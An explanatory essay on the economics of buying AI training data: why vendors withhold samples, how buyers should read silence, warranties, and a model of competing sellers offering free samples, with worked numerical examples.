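For example, suppose good datasets are worth 100, bad ones are worth nothing, and half of all datasets are good. Suppose 80% of vendors have tested their data. A vendor can prove the result of a test but can't prove that it never ran one. Out of 100 vendors, 40 know their data are good, 40 know their data are bad, and 20 don't know. The 40 with good results publish them and receive 100 each. The other 60 stay silent, and 10 of them have good data without knowing it. A silent vendor's dataset is worth 1,000/60 on average,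 or about 17.

No vendor can improve on this. Vendors with bad results receive 17 for worthless data and would receive nothing if they published. Untested vendors, whose datasets are worth 50 on average, would like to set themselves apart but have no result to show. Any of them that needs more than 17 to cover its costs will leave the market, and if all the untested vendors leave, the lab can again be certain that a silent vendor's data are bad.

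More generally, if a share *q* of datasets is good and a share *t* of vendors have tested theirs, a silent vendor's dataset is worth

100 × *q*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *qt*)

on average. Georgiadis, in *Module 13*, of a course on information economics, derives this result for any two quality levels. With half of the datasets good, silence is worth 33 if half of vendors test and about 5 if 95% do. So the lab needs at least a rough idea of how common testing is before it can decide how suspicious to be.

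Georgiadis also asks whether a seller would pay for a test. In the example, an untested vendor receives 17. A vendor that tests has an even chance of receiving 100, and otherwise it stays silent and receives 17, so testing raises its average payment by about 42. If the lab could force vendors to reveal every result, a tested vendor would receive 100 or nothing with equal probability, and an untested one would receive 50. No vendor would then gain on average by paying for a test. A lab that insists on seeing every test result may therefore end up with vendors that don't test.

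The model has to be adapted for samples, because a vendor that has never tested its data has no test report to show but can still send a sample. Ignorance is therefore a much weaker excuse for refusing a sample than for lacking a report. If the lab can judge the whole dataset from a sample, a vendor that hasn't tested its data has an even chance of receiving 100 or nothing by sending one. That is 50 on average, much better than the 17 it would receive by staying silent. So these vendors send samples too, and only the vendors that know their data are bad refuse. The lab should then value a silent vendor's data at zero.

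A missing sample is easier to excuse if the vendor can't risk sending one, or if the lab would learn very little from a sample. A vendor that makes data to order has nothing to send before the work begins, so a missing sample isn't evidence against that vendor.

### When showing data is costly

Grossman acknowledges that his result fails when disclosure is costly. In the example with four qualities, suppose that proving quality costs a vendor 10. The vendors whose data are worth 100 and 28 still disclose. The vendor whose data are worth 8 would lose money by disclosing, so it stays silent along with the vendor whose data are worthless, and the lab pays each of them 4. If the cost rises to 30, the vendor whose data are worth 28 would lose money too, so only the best vendor discloses and the lab pays each of the others 12. If the cost exceeds 88, no vendor discloses.

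If providing a sample costs the vendor 30, a missing sample is still bad news because it rules out the best dataset. But the lab shouldn't assume the worst, since a vendor who provides no sample may have data worth 28.

Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces a firm's future cash flows. A sample of training data usually fits the definition, because the sample is part of the product. How much an honest vendor loses by showing one depends on what the lab can do with the items, but the size of the request is a useful guide. In the Beijing order, 20 items would have cost only 1,000 yuan at list price. A vendor that won't show even that many is probably not worried about lost sales, though one that refuses to hand over 10,000 may well be. Licensors are an exception, because a company that sells its e-mails and business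 records may have promised its customers or staff not to show them to anyone before a contract is in place.

The way a sale is organized can also matter. The Paris School of Economics' *Selling with Evidence* summarizes a model by the economists Koessler and Skreta in which the seller can use more elaborate sales procedures than a fixed price. Even a seller of a good product may then choose not to tell the buyer everything. Data contracts are often negotiated individually, so this exception could apply to them.

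### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Economists have tested the remaining assumption, that the buyer is sceptical, in the laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes an experiment in which a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and a second player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should report everything except a 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent.

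The 324 participants played 45 rounds each. Senders reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s. Hiding a 2 made sense because receivers guessed too high when a sender reported nothing. Their average guess in those cases was between 2.2 and 2.3 when participants got no feedback between rounds. In another version with numbers from 1 to 10, hidden numbers averaged 2.6, while receivers' guesses averaged 3.4.

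Receivers understood that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. They therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one of those numbers. Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't noticeably improve their guesses, and taking turns as the sender, without feedback, did little to help.

When participants learned the secret number and the guess after every round, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high by the last 15 rounds. Showing them statistics on how often senders had reported each number did not have this effect.

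Sellers may also fail to reason far enough. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) studied this in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, with 264 participants in groups of six. Each participant played a worker with a productivity of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 or 200. Workers who revealed their productivity received it as a wage, minus a cost, while those who hid it received the average productivity of all who hid theirs. A formula set the wages, so the experiment tested only the behaviour of the workers, who were the informed side.

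All workers except the least productive should reveal, but when revealing costs 100, most of them have to think several steps ahead. If everyone hides, each worker receives 483. The best worker can get 507 by revealing. The second-best would get only 482, so that worker should reveal only if they expect the best worker to, which would lower the average among the rest to 458. The third-best has to expect the second-best to reason this way, and so on down to the fifth. When revealing costs 28, the top three gain by revealing even if everyone else hides.

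In half of the groups, participants could see each other's current choices and the resulting payoffs, so they didn't have to predict anything. The table shows how often the five workers who should have revealed did so.

| Cost of revealing | Others' choices hidden | Others' choices visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| 28 | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 55% | 67% |

Lower costs clearly increased disclosure. The results also suggest that a vendor is more likely to offer samples if it can see its rivals doing so, but this evidence is weaker, and at the higher cost the effect was not statistically significant. Vendors can see the samples that rivals publish on their websites, but not those sent privately to labs.

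Some experiments have found behaviour closer to the theory. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, Li and Schipper (2020) let sellers make truthful but vague statements and observed fairly sophisticated reasoning.

A vendor may be open about one quality of a dataset and silent about another. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested a similar situation by giving some senders two secret numbers instead of one. Senders could report both, one or neither. They reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5% with one number, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a partial report. But receivers were no more suspicious than before, and their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers. A lab could make the same mistake with a vendor that publishes its error rate but doesn't mention whether it has checked for leaked test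 questions.

Field evidence also suggests that sellers often withhold bad news and that buyers don't always assume the worst when they do. Jin and colleagues cite research on film studios that don't show weaker films to critics before release, and on business schools that are less likely to display their rankings when they rank low. Cinema audiences don't seem to fully realize that films without early reviews tend to be worse.

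Laws that force sellers to disclose provide a better test. If buyers already assumed the worst about silent sellers, such a law should barely change what they buy. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) cites two cases in which buying did change. Sales of high-fat salad dressings fell sharply after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, and restaurant sales in Los Angeles County became more sensitive to hygiene after restaurants had to display their hygiene grades. Part of the effect may have come from the labels and grades being easy to notice and compare. Hotz and Xiao also note that used-car dealers, restaurants and hospitals have all lobbied against compulsory disclosure, which would make little sense if buyers already assumed the worst when they stayed silent.

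None of these buyers is much like an AI lab, which employs specialists, spends large sums and can run ablations on what it buys. Ablations provide something like the feedback that worked in the successful experiment, though they take longer and the results are noisier. But the lab learns nothing about data it decided not to buy. It would come closest to that experiment by recording which vendors refused to provide samples and, when it bought from them anyway, how good the data turned out to be. A small company that buys one dataset a year has no such record, and is more likely to overestimate the quality of data from a vendor that doesn't provide a sample.

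### What a warranty could cover

A vendor that can't easily prove the quality of its data in advance can offer a warranty, promising to pay if the data turn out to be bad. Grossman shows that a buyer can draw conclusions from a missing warranty much as it can from missing evidence.

Suppose a dataset is worth 100 to a lab if it improves the lab's model and nothing if it doesn't. A careful vendor's data work 90% of the time and a careless vendor's 50%. Either vendor could charge 100 and promise a full refund if the data fail. The lab would lose nothing by buying from the careless vendor, so it wouldn't need to know which vendor was careful. After refunds, the careful vendor would keep 90 on average and the careless one 50.

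Suppose instead that a vendor asks for 70 with no refund. The careful vendor would give up 20 by making this offer, while the careless one would gain 20. The lab should conclude that the vendor is careless and that the data are worth only 50 on average, and refuse. The same is true at any other price, because a vendor prefers to sell without a warranty only if the price is more than its data are worth on average. Grossman's buyer also dislikes risk, which gives a good seller another reason to offer full cover.

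The argument requires an event that both sides can observe, such as a car breaking down, and that the buyer can't cause. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more often, and training data help show why they might not.

Facts about the items are the easiest to cover with a guarantee. A vendor could guarantee the number of items, the share of duplicates or the absence of questions from a named list of tests. It could also guarantee that no more than 2% of the answers are wrong and let independent experts check a random selection. These promises would deal with many noisy datasets and some contaminated ones, but they would do little about unrepresentative data, because every item in it may be correct.

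A warranty on results would cover that case. The vendor might promise that a certain model will gain at least three points on an agreed test after training on the data. But the lab controls the training and could do it badly, on purpose or by accident. A customer has to return a diamond to get a refund, but a lab can return the files and still keep a copy, along with whatever its model has learned. A dishonest lab could therefore get good data for free by reporting that the model had missed the target. The two sides could avoid this by having a third party run the test, though they would have to let it handle the data.

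The hardest defects to cover with a guarantee are those the lab may never trace to their source. A lab mixes data from many vendors, and a fault may appear months later or only in response to an unusual request. Suppose a worthless dataset sells for 100 and the lab has a 10% chance of tracing the problem to the vendor. Promising a refund costs a bad vendor only 10 on average, so it can make the promise and still expect to keep 90. The promised payment would have to be 1,000 to remove the vendor's expected gain.

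A payment of 1,000 creates problems for honest vendors. If the lab wrongly blames a good vendor 2% of the time, the promise costs that vendor 20 on average. The lower the chance of tracing a real defect, the larger the payment has to be, and the more these mistakes cost. If the lab blames good and bad vendors equally often, it can't use the warranty to tell them apart. A small vendor might also be unable to pay, or might close before the lab asked for the money. The lab could hold back some of the price as security, but at most the full 100, which isn't enough when it traces only one defect in ten.

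A vendor could instead guarantee how it made the data. It might promise that named experts wrote every answer without AI, keep records of their work and let the lab inspect these at any time. The lab then wouldn't have to wait for its model to fail. But this promise is only as reliable as the records, and Cox's report shows how hard it can be to prove that someone used AI.

Grossman assumes that the seller knows how good its product is, but a warranty can be useful even when the seller doesn't know. If the main contractor in the Beijing order had owed the lab a refund for every scripted answer found in an audit, it would have had a good reason to check what its subcontractors were sending.

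## When competing sellers offer samples and when they all refuse

A lab that wants legal questions written by lawyers can usually ask more than one vendor. If one offers a sample, the others risk losing the order by refusing, so competition ought to make samples common.

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, ICML 2026) presents a model in which every seller offers the largest sample allowed if there are enough sellers. But for any number of sellers, there can also be a stable outcome in which nobody offers a sample, provided that good data are much better than bad data. One unusual reason for refusing is that a good sample may win the order but also convince the buyer that it needs less data.

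### The order of moves

The buyer in the model wants to estimate a number, such as the average time lawyers take to review a certain kind of contract. Each item of data is a measurement of that number with a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and average out to zero for every seller. Their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, is *σ*<sub>L</sub> for good data and a larger value, *σ*<sub>H</sub>, for bad data.

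The buyer and the sellers move in this order:

1. Each seller commits to a number of free items, from zero up to a maximum *M*. It can't choose exactly one, because a single measurement shows nothing about how widely the measurements vary. It doesn't yet know whether its data will be good.
2. A buyer arrives. Each seller learns whether its data are good for this buyer, which happens with probability *μ*, and what each item will cost it to supply.
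3. Each seller hands over the free items it promised and reports its cost, which it may exaggerate.
4. The buyer judges each seller's data from the free items, then decides whom to buy from, how many items to buy and how much to pay.

The buyer may use the free items only to judge quality, as under an evaluation-only licence, and can't include them in its estimate. Unlike in Boom's model, a sample therefore doesn't replace part of the purchase. Free items also cost the seller nothing, so a seller that refuses to offer them isn't doing so to save money.

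### How the buyer judges a sample

The buyer calculates the sample variance *S*², which measures how far the free items are from their own average. The buyer can do this without knowing anything about the number it is trying to estimate. If the items are close together, the data are probably good.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, tells the buyer how much to change its mind. Before seeing a sample of *m* items, the buyer puts the odds that the data are good at *μ*/(1 − *μ*). It then multiplies these odds by

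*Λ* = (*σ*<sub>H</sub>/*σ*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>*m*−1</sup> × exp[−½(*m* − 1)*S*²(1/*σ*<sub>L</sub>² − 1/*σ*<sub>H</sub>²)]

which is how many times more likely the observed variance is with good data than with bad.

In their simulations, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set *σ*<sub>H</sub> to 50, *μ* to 0.6 and *M* to 5, and tried many values of *σ*<sub>L</sub>. With *σ*<sub>L</sub> at 5, the typical error is 5 minutes in good data and 50 minutes in bad data. The odds that a seller's data are good start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the seller's two free items differ by 4 minutes, *S*² is 8 and *Λ* is about 8.5, which raises the odds to 12.8, or a probability of 93%. If the items differ by 20 minutes, the probability falls to 22%, and at 40 minutes the data are almost certainly bad.

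The buyer then works out the variance it expects from each seller:

*σ̄*² = Pr(good) × *σ*<sub>L</sub>² + Pr(bad) × *σ*<sub>H</sub>²

For a seller that gives no sample, this is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 2,500, or 1,015. The square root, *σ̄*, is about 32. The buyer thinks such a seller is more likely good than bad, but bad data are so much worse that the buyer must plan for data closer to bad than to good.

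### How the buyer chooses a seller and a quantity

The buyer doesn't know the sellers' costs. If it paid whatever cost a seller reported, every seller would exaggerate. It therefore has to pay more than cost, and the excess is the sellers' profit.

Economists account for it with a *virtual cost*:

*ψ*(*c*) = *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

Here *c* is the seller's actual cost per item, *F*(*c*) is the probability that a seller's cost is below *c*, and *f*(*c*) is the density of costs at *c*, or how common costs very close to *c* are. The fraction is included because a buyer willing to buy from a seller with cost *c* must also pay sellers with lower costs more, since they could have claimed their cost was *c*. In the simulations, costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2, so *ψ*(*c*) = 2*c* − 0.5. An item that costs the seller 1 therefore has a virtual cost of 1.5.

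If the buyer takes *n* items from one seller, it wants to keep the following sum as small as possible:

*σ̄*²/*n* + *λψ*(*c*)*n*

The first part is the expected squared error of its estimate, which falls as it buys more. The second is the expected payment multiplied by *λ*, which measures how much the buyer cares about money compared with accuracy. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

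*n*\* = *σ̄* / √(*λψ*(*c*))

With *λ* at 0.007 and a cost of 1, the buyer takes about 311 items from a seller whose quality it doesn't know, about 49 from a seller it knows to be good, and about 488 from one it knows to be bad. The 49 good items give a better estimate than the 311 items of unknown quality, with an expected squared error of about 0.5 compared with 3.3.

At the best quantity, the sum is 2*σ̄*√(*λψ*(*c*)). The buyer therefore chooses the seller with the lowest *σ̄*²*ψ*(*c*), a score that combines expected quality with virtual cost. The buyer gains nothing by splitting the order, because all the sellers measure the same number and the one with the lowest score provides the most accuracy for the money.

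The buyer can't purchase a fraction of an item, so it rounds *n*\* down. This makes its result worse by a factor of at most 1/(*n*\* − 1), or about 2% when it buys 49 items. The equilibria are approximate only because of this rounding. The sellers' choices are exactly optimal, given how the buyer behaves.

### Why two sellers may both refuse

The table shows a seller's expected profit, with the settings above, when its rivals all offer no samples. The seller can do the same, offer two free items, or offer a sample that reveals its quality completely. Five items reveal it almost completely.

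| Number of sellers | What the seller does | Profit if its data are good | Profit if its data are bad | Average profit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Stays silent | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | Offers two items | 85 | 26 | 62 |
| 2 | Reveals its quality | 30 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | Stays silent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Offers two items | 61 | 9 | 40 |
| 10 | Reveals its quality | 30 | 0 | 18 |

When there are two sellers and one refuses to offer a sample, the other does best to refuse too. It must decide before it knows whether its own data are good, but offering a sample leaves it worse off either way. If the sample reveals good data, the seller is certain to win instead of having an even chance, but its order shrinks by more than four fifths. If the sample reveals bad data, the seller usually loses to the rival that offered none.

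The theorem on silence generalizes this example. For any number of sellers, there are values of *σ*<sub>L</sub>, *σ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ* for which it is an equilibrium for all of them to offer no samples. The proof uses a very wide gap between good and bad data. Sellers that offer no samples then receive large orders, because the buyer is worried about bad data. Even two free items would reveal the quality of a seller's data almost completely, so a good seller that offered them would win a much smaller order, and a bad one would never be chosen.

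The proof also assumes that good data are common, so that a bad seller is never chosen. With the simulated range of costs, more than 93% of sellers would have to be good. This assumption makes the proof easier, but sellers can stay silent without it, since the table shows two sellers staying silent when only 60% of sellers are good.

### Why a small sample can be better than a revealing one

In the table, two free items are always more profitable than a fully revealing sample. The explanation is that two items can never convince the buyer completely. Even if they are identical, so that *S*² is zero, *Λ* can't exceed (*σ*<sub>H</sub>/*σ*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>*m*−1</sup>. A lemma in the paper uses this to show that *σ̄*² can't fall below

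*σ*<sub>L</sub>² + (*σ*<sub>H</sub>² − *σ*<sub>L</sub>²) / [1 + (*μ*/(1 − *μ*))(*σ*<sub>H</sub>/*σ*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>*m*−1</sup>]

In the example, the limits are as follows.

| Free items | Lowest possible *σ̄*² | Items the buyer then takes at a cost of 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,015 | 311 |
| 2 | 180 | 131 |
| 3 | 41 | 63 |
| 4 | 26.6 | 50 |
| 5 | 25.2 | 49 |

A seller with a *σ̄*² of 180 usually beats rivals that offer no sample, since theirs is 1,015. But the buyer still sees a 6% chance that the data are bad, so it buys 131 items instead of 49 to protect itself. The seller wins almost as often as it would with a perfect sample and sells more than twice as much.

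A vendor might therefore prefer to give a sample just large enough to win the order. In this model, a vendor may refuse a lab's request for a larger sample because it would show that the vendor's data are excellent, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the vendor is hiding bad data.

### Why a crowd of sellers offers everything

The more sellers there are, the less each earns when all of them refuse to offer samples. With three sellers in the example, each earns about 38 if they all refuse. A seller that offered two items as a sample would earn about 40 with ten sellers in the market, and more with three because it would have fewer rivals to beat. A third seller is therefore enough to give a seller reason to offer a sample when the others refuse.

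The theorem on competition shows that, for any fixed *σ*<sub>L</sub>, *σ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ*, all sellers offer the maximum once there are enough of them. This is the only equilibrium as long as the buyer follows the purchasing rule above.

The proof relies on the same limits. In the example, a seller that offers four items can never get *σ̄*² below 26.6, while one that offers five may get it as low as 25.2. No four-item seller can beat a five-item seller that happens to have both a near-perfect sample and a very low cost. Each extra five-item seller is another chance for this to happen, so the probability that a four-item seller wins shrinks exponentially. The profit from offering five items also shrinks, because more sellers share the orders, but much more slowly. With enough sellers, offering the maximum is therefore better.

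It is hard to tell from the proof how many sellers that takes, because the proof needs only a tiny advantage from the fifth item. A seller with a perfect sample would also need a cost in the lowest 1% of the range to be certain of beating every four-item seller. If the maximum were 20 items, the twentieth would give an even smaller advantage.

The two theorems are compatible. For a given number of sellers, a wide enough gap between good and bad data can lead them all to refuse samples, but for a given gap, having enough sellers will ensure that at least one offers them. With ten sellers and the other settings unchanged, refusal by all of them becomes stable only once *σ*<sub>H</sub> reaches a threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 times *σ*<sub>L</sub>.

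Sellers would be better off if they could agree not to offer samples. With ten sellers, each earns about 5 if all stay silent, but only a little over 1 if all reveal their quality. A seller that stays silent while the other nine reveal theirs earns almost nothing, so it does better by revealing too. With two sellers, each earns 71 if both stay silent and 29 if both reveal. If only one reveals, the silent seller still earns 63, more than it would by revealing too, because it wins a large order whenever its rival's data turn out to be bad.

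The assumption that free items cost the seller nothing matters more in a crowded market, where profits are small. Items in the example cost an average of 1.25 each to supply. If free items cost as much as sold ones, giving away five would cost a seller more than 6, several times what it earns when all ten sellers reveal their quality, so they couldn't all afford to do it. The assumption makes more sense for finished datasets, which cost almost nothing to copy. But then the items that the buyer pays for should also cost almost nothing to supply, unless handing them over has some other drawback, such as a loss of privacy.

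### What happens between the extremes

To see what happens between these extremes, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated markets with two to ten sellers and with *σ*<sub>H</sub> between 2 and 300 times *σ*<sub>L</sub>. For each combination, they checked whether a seller could earn more by changing its sample size when all the others offered the same number of items. They estimated profits from 100,000 random draws and counted a sample size as an equilibrium only if it was clearly more profitable than every alternative.

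- When the gap between good and bad data was small or there were many sellers, the only equilibrium they found was for everyone to offer all five items. With ten sellers, this was true at every gap they tried.
- When the gap was wide and there were few sellers, it was an equilibrium for everyone to offer nothing.
- Between these regions, everyone offered two items. This happened at some gap for every number of sellers from two to nine.
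- In some markets, offering nothing and offering two items were both equilibria. With five sellers, this was the case when *σ*<sub>H</sub> was between 140 and 250 times *σ*<sub>L</sub>, and with six sellers when it was 300 times.

In the remaining markets, the simulations showed no equilibrium in which all sellers did the same thing. One may still have existed, since the method misses cases in which the alternatives are almost equally profitable. The simulations also didn't cover equilibria in which only some sellers offer samples.

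Where two equilibria exist, sellers in one market may all offer samples while sellers in a similar market all refuse. A seller loses nothing by refusing if its rivals also refuse, but it does lose if they all offer samples. So when a lab never receives samples from vendors of one kind of data, even though vendors of similar data offer them routinely, the reason may be that no vendor benefits from being the only one to offer them.

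The widest gaps between *σ*<sub>H</sub> and *σ*<sub>L</sub> are probably unrealistic. When *σ*<sub>H</sub> is 300 times *σ*<sub>L</sub>, good data are so precise that a buyer who recognizes them purchases only one or two items. A good seller then has an obvious reason to hide its quality, but labs probably don't buy training data in such small quantities.

### Whether competition generally leads to disclosure

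Competition also encourages disclosure in other models. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, studied senders that compete for one receiver by revealing information about the quality of their proposals. Each sender reveals more as the number of competitors grows, and in the limit they reveal everything. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver chooses one of several senders after they have committed to what they will reveal. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information.

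But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on what kinds of evidence each party can produce. The data sellers here can produce only one kind, a random sample of a chosen size. *Competitive Information Disclosure to an Auctioneer* describes a trade-off similar to the sellers', in which a bidder who reveals more about how much it values an object is more likely to win it but keeps less of the gain.

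A laboratory experiment also raises some doubt about whether people behave this way. In Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition*, some senders still withheld information when they had to compete.

A training-data vendor competes only with the vendors who could fill the same order. Hundreds of firms may sell labelled images, but perhaps only two or three hold the maintenance records of a certain kind of aircraft engine, so labs are likely to get more and larger samples of the images than of the records. The Chinese vendors who hurry to send samples before their rivals are behaving as the theorem on competition would suggest, though one insider's account can't show that competition is the reason.

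A large lab, unlike the buyer in the model, can also refuse to consider any vendor that doesn't provide a sample. Two vendors that would both have withheld samples then have to choose between providing one and losing the order. They will provide one if they believe the lab, but they may doubt it, because if both refuse, the lab will still need the data and would rather buy from one of them than from nobody.

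### What changes if sellers know their quality

Every seller in the model chooses its sample size before it knows how good its data will be, so the choice can't reveal anything about quality. If a seller gives no sample, the buyer still puts the chance of good data at 60%.

A seller may decide whether to offer samples before it knows how good its data will be for a given buyer. *Selling Data To a Machine Learner* argues that neither side knows in advance how useful a dataset will be, because the seller can't see the buyer's model and the buyer can't see the data. A vendor may also set a general policy on samples long before a particular lab asks for one, or agree to supply a trial batch before it knows which contractors will be free to do the work.

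The vendor of a finished dataset is more likely to know how noisy it is. If good sellers offer samples and bad ones refuse, buyers can infer quality from that choice. Koessler and Skreta (2022) studied this problem in *Informed Information Design*, where the person choosing what kind of evidence to produce already knows the truth. They note that customers may think less of a product if the seller designs tests that are unlikely to find its faults.

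One of their examples is a prosecutor who wants a long sentence. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below one third, imposes 20 years if it is between one third and two thirds, and imposes 30 years if it is higher. Suppose one defendant in six is guilty. A prosecutor who must choose an investigation before knowing the truth does best with a vague one that implicates every guilty defendant but also 40% of innocent ones. When it implicates a defendant, the judge puts the probability of guilt at one third and imposes 20 years. A prosecutor who already knows that the defendant is guilty would rather prove it and get 30 years.

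By this logic, sellers who know that their data are good should be more willing to offer samples than sellers who don't know. But in the example with two sellers, this may not be enough to end the silence. A seller that knows its data are good would earn 85 by offering two items and 71 by staying silent, while a bad seller would earn only 26 by making the offer. A careful buyer would realize that only good sellers would make the offer, and would conclude from the offer alone that the data are good. It would then order 49 items at a cost of 1, and the seller would earn about 30. Because this is less than 71, even a good seller that anticipates the buyer's reasoning stays silent.

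The buyer can't force good sellers to reveal their quality by assuming the worst about silent ones, either. Suppose the buyer does assume this, samples are fully revealing, and the rival reveals its quality whenever its data are good. A good seller would then earn about 18 by revealing its quality and 44 by staying silent. A silent seller loses to a good rival but has an even chance of beating a bad one. If it wins, the buyer places a very large order because it expects terrible data.

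Good sellers here don't want buyers to recognize them, so the unravelling argument, which assumes they do, doesn't apply. The result changes as more sellers compete. With three sellers, either everyone stays silent or all the good ones reveal their quality, and both outcomes are stable. With four, a good seller would earn about 24 by staying silent and 30 by revealing its quality, so the good sellers reveal it and the buyer can correctly conclude that the silent ones are bad. Whether refusal is a sign of bad data therefore depends on both what the seller knows and how many rivals it has.

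These figures assume that a sample can conclusively show quality. *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014) examines what happens when it can't. In its model, a sender of high or low quality chooses a test and seeks approval from a receiver who wants to approve only high quality. If a perfect test is available, the high-quality sender always gets approval because it can always choose that test. If no available test can ever prove high quality, almost any test can be an equilibrium choice, including a useless one, because the receiver can treat any unexpected choice as a sign of low quality, which deters senders from switching tests.

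Samples of noisy data belong to this second case, since a bad seller could produce even identical items by luck. If a lab suspects any vendor that departs from the usual practice, an uninformative practice may survive among vendors that know exactly how good their data are. Perez-Richet argues that the most reasonable prediction is the outcome that high-quality senders like best. But if the buyer is already inclined to approve and can use only tests within a limited range of precision, those senders may prefer either the least precise test or the most precise one, and a small change in the range can switch the outcome. By analogy, if a marketplace slightly raised its limit on sample size, good vendors might switch from offering the smallest samples to offering the largest.

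### When buyers want less of bad data

Refusing to offer samples is profitable for good sellers mainly because the buyer orders more when it expects worse data. Ordering more makes sense when the buyer is calculating an average, since random errors cancel out over many measurements. This is true of some training data work. For example, a lab that wants a reliable score for a chatbot's answer can average several people's ratings, and it needs more ratings if the raters are careless.

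But labs usually respond to bad data by buying less or going elsewhere. Suppose the buyer in the example always ordered 311 items but otherwise chose between sellers in the same way. With two sellers, each would earn about 78 if both stayed silent. A seller that revealed its quality would earn about 142 on average, including cases where its data turned out to be bad. Being recognized as good would no longer reduce its sales, so even two sellers would not both stay silent.

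This makes the theorem on silence a weaker explanation for why vendors of training data refuse samples. The theorem probably applies best to noisy ratings and measurements. It applies least to poisoned data, because buying more poisoned data doesn't cancel out the harm and may add to it. A lab that suspects poisoning has no reason to order more as a precaution, so an honest vendor gains nothing by leaving the lab in doubt.

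Zheng and colleagues also found that good sellers may prefer an uncertain buyer, but for a different reason. Their seller receives an average price for data that it would otherwise have to give away or hold back. This reason doesn't require the buyer to order more when the data is worse, so it could still apply when the buyer doesn't.

### What the sample variance misses

The model has to assume that each seller's free items are honest random draws from the same source as the items it later sells, because the buyer's test would otherwise be very easy to cheat. The best possible sample has identical items, so a dishonest seller could make up five similar numbers. A script that generates uniform answers could also do well without any special effort to deceive.

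*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2026) studies a similar market, in which buyers also want to estimate the average of a normal distribution. It designs payments that give data collectors a reason to report their data truthfully, rather than assuming that they will.

Public promises about samples may not solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can then run more in private and show only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this, and the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively after its ideal test, the sender does worse than it would if it couldn't run extra tests. So a vendor that promises five random items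 may not get full credit for them, because the lab knows the vendor could have drawn more and shown only the best.

Even an honest sample can mislead this buyer, because the model assumes that sellers differ only in the size of their random errors. Suppose that one vendor's software always starts timing lawyers 30 minutes late. Its measurements are all about 30 minutes too low, but they are so consistent that the vendor looks excellent. The buyer takes 49 items and expects its estimate to be off by less than a minute, but the estimate is off by half an hour. Buying more from the same vendor wouldn't remove this error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest adding such biases to the model in future work.

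A buyer could catch the late timer by comparing sellers, since one sample averaging 60 minutes would look suspicious beside nine averaging near 90. The buyer in the model looks only at how much each seller's items vary. But comparison would fail if most vendors made the same mistake, as they might if they hired from the same pool of contractors. Judging by variation alone can also mislead a buyer of graded answers. A vendor whose graders all follow the same mistaken instruction will produce very consistent grades, so it will beat a vendor whose graders understand the task but sometimes disagree.

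## What an honest seller loses by giving data away

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that free items cost the seller nothing and that the buyer uses them only to judge quality. In practice, a lab that receives a file can usually keep it and train on it. A vendor with excellent data may refuse to provide a sample simply because the sample is part of what it sells.

### Arrow's paradox

Sellers of information had this problem long before anyone sold training data. Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead go by the average value of similar information in the past, but an average price can lead to adverse selection.

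The paradox is strongest for a single fact. Someone who has discovered that a certain metal resists high heat can hardly reveal only part of the discovery. But a dataset has many items, so its seller can show some and keep the rest.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, adds that buyers can often tell in advance whether information would be relevant to them. They doubt whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. A lab that orders 10,000 tax questions with answers knows what it wants them for before it sees any, but not whether the vendor's experts can answer them correctly or whether the vendor will deliver the experts' work.

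A sample can settle some of these doubts. *From Doubt to Devotion* (2023), a study of free trials, notes that cheap access to data can prove the data's quality but may reduce the value of the rest. How much the seller loses depends on how much of the dataset's value is in the sample.

### How much of the value is in a sample

Suppose, as before, that a buyer wants to estimate the average time lawyers take to review a contract. The variance of its initial estimate is 100, which means that the estimate is typically off by about 10 minutes. Each item in the dataset is a measurement that also has a variance of 100. After *n* items, the variance of the buyer's estimate is

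1 / (1/100 + *n*/100) = 100 / (1 + *n*)

The whole dataset of 100 items reduces the variance from 100 to about 1. The first 10 items alone reduce it to about 9, which is 92% of the total reduction. If the buyer pays in proportion to the reduction in variance, a seller that gives away a tenth of its data gives away more than nine tenths of the dataset's value.

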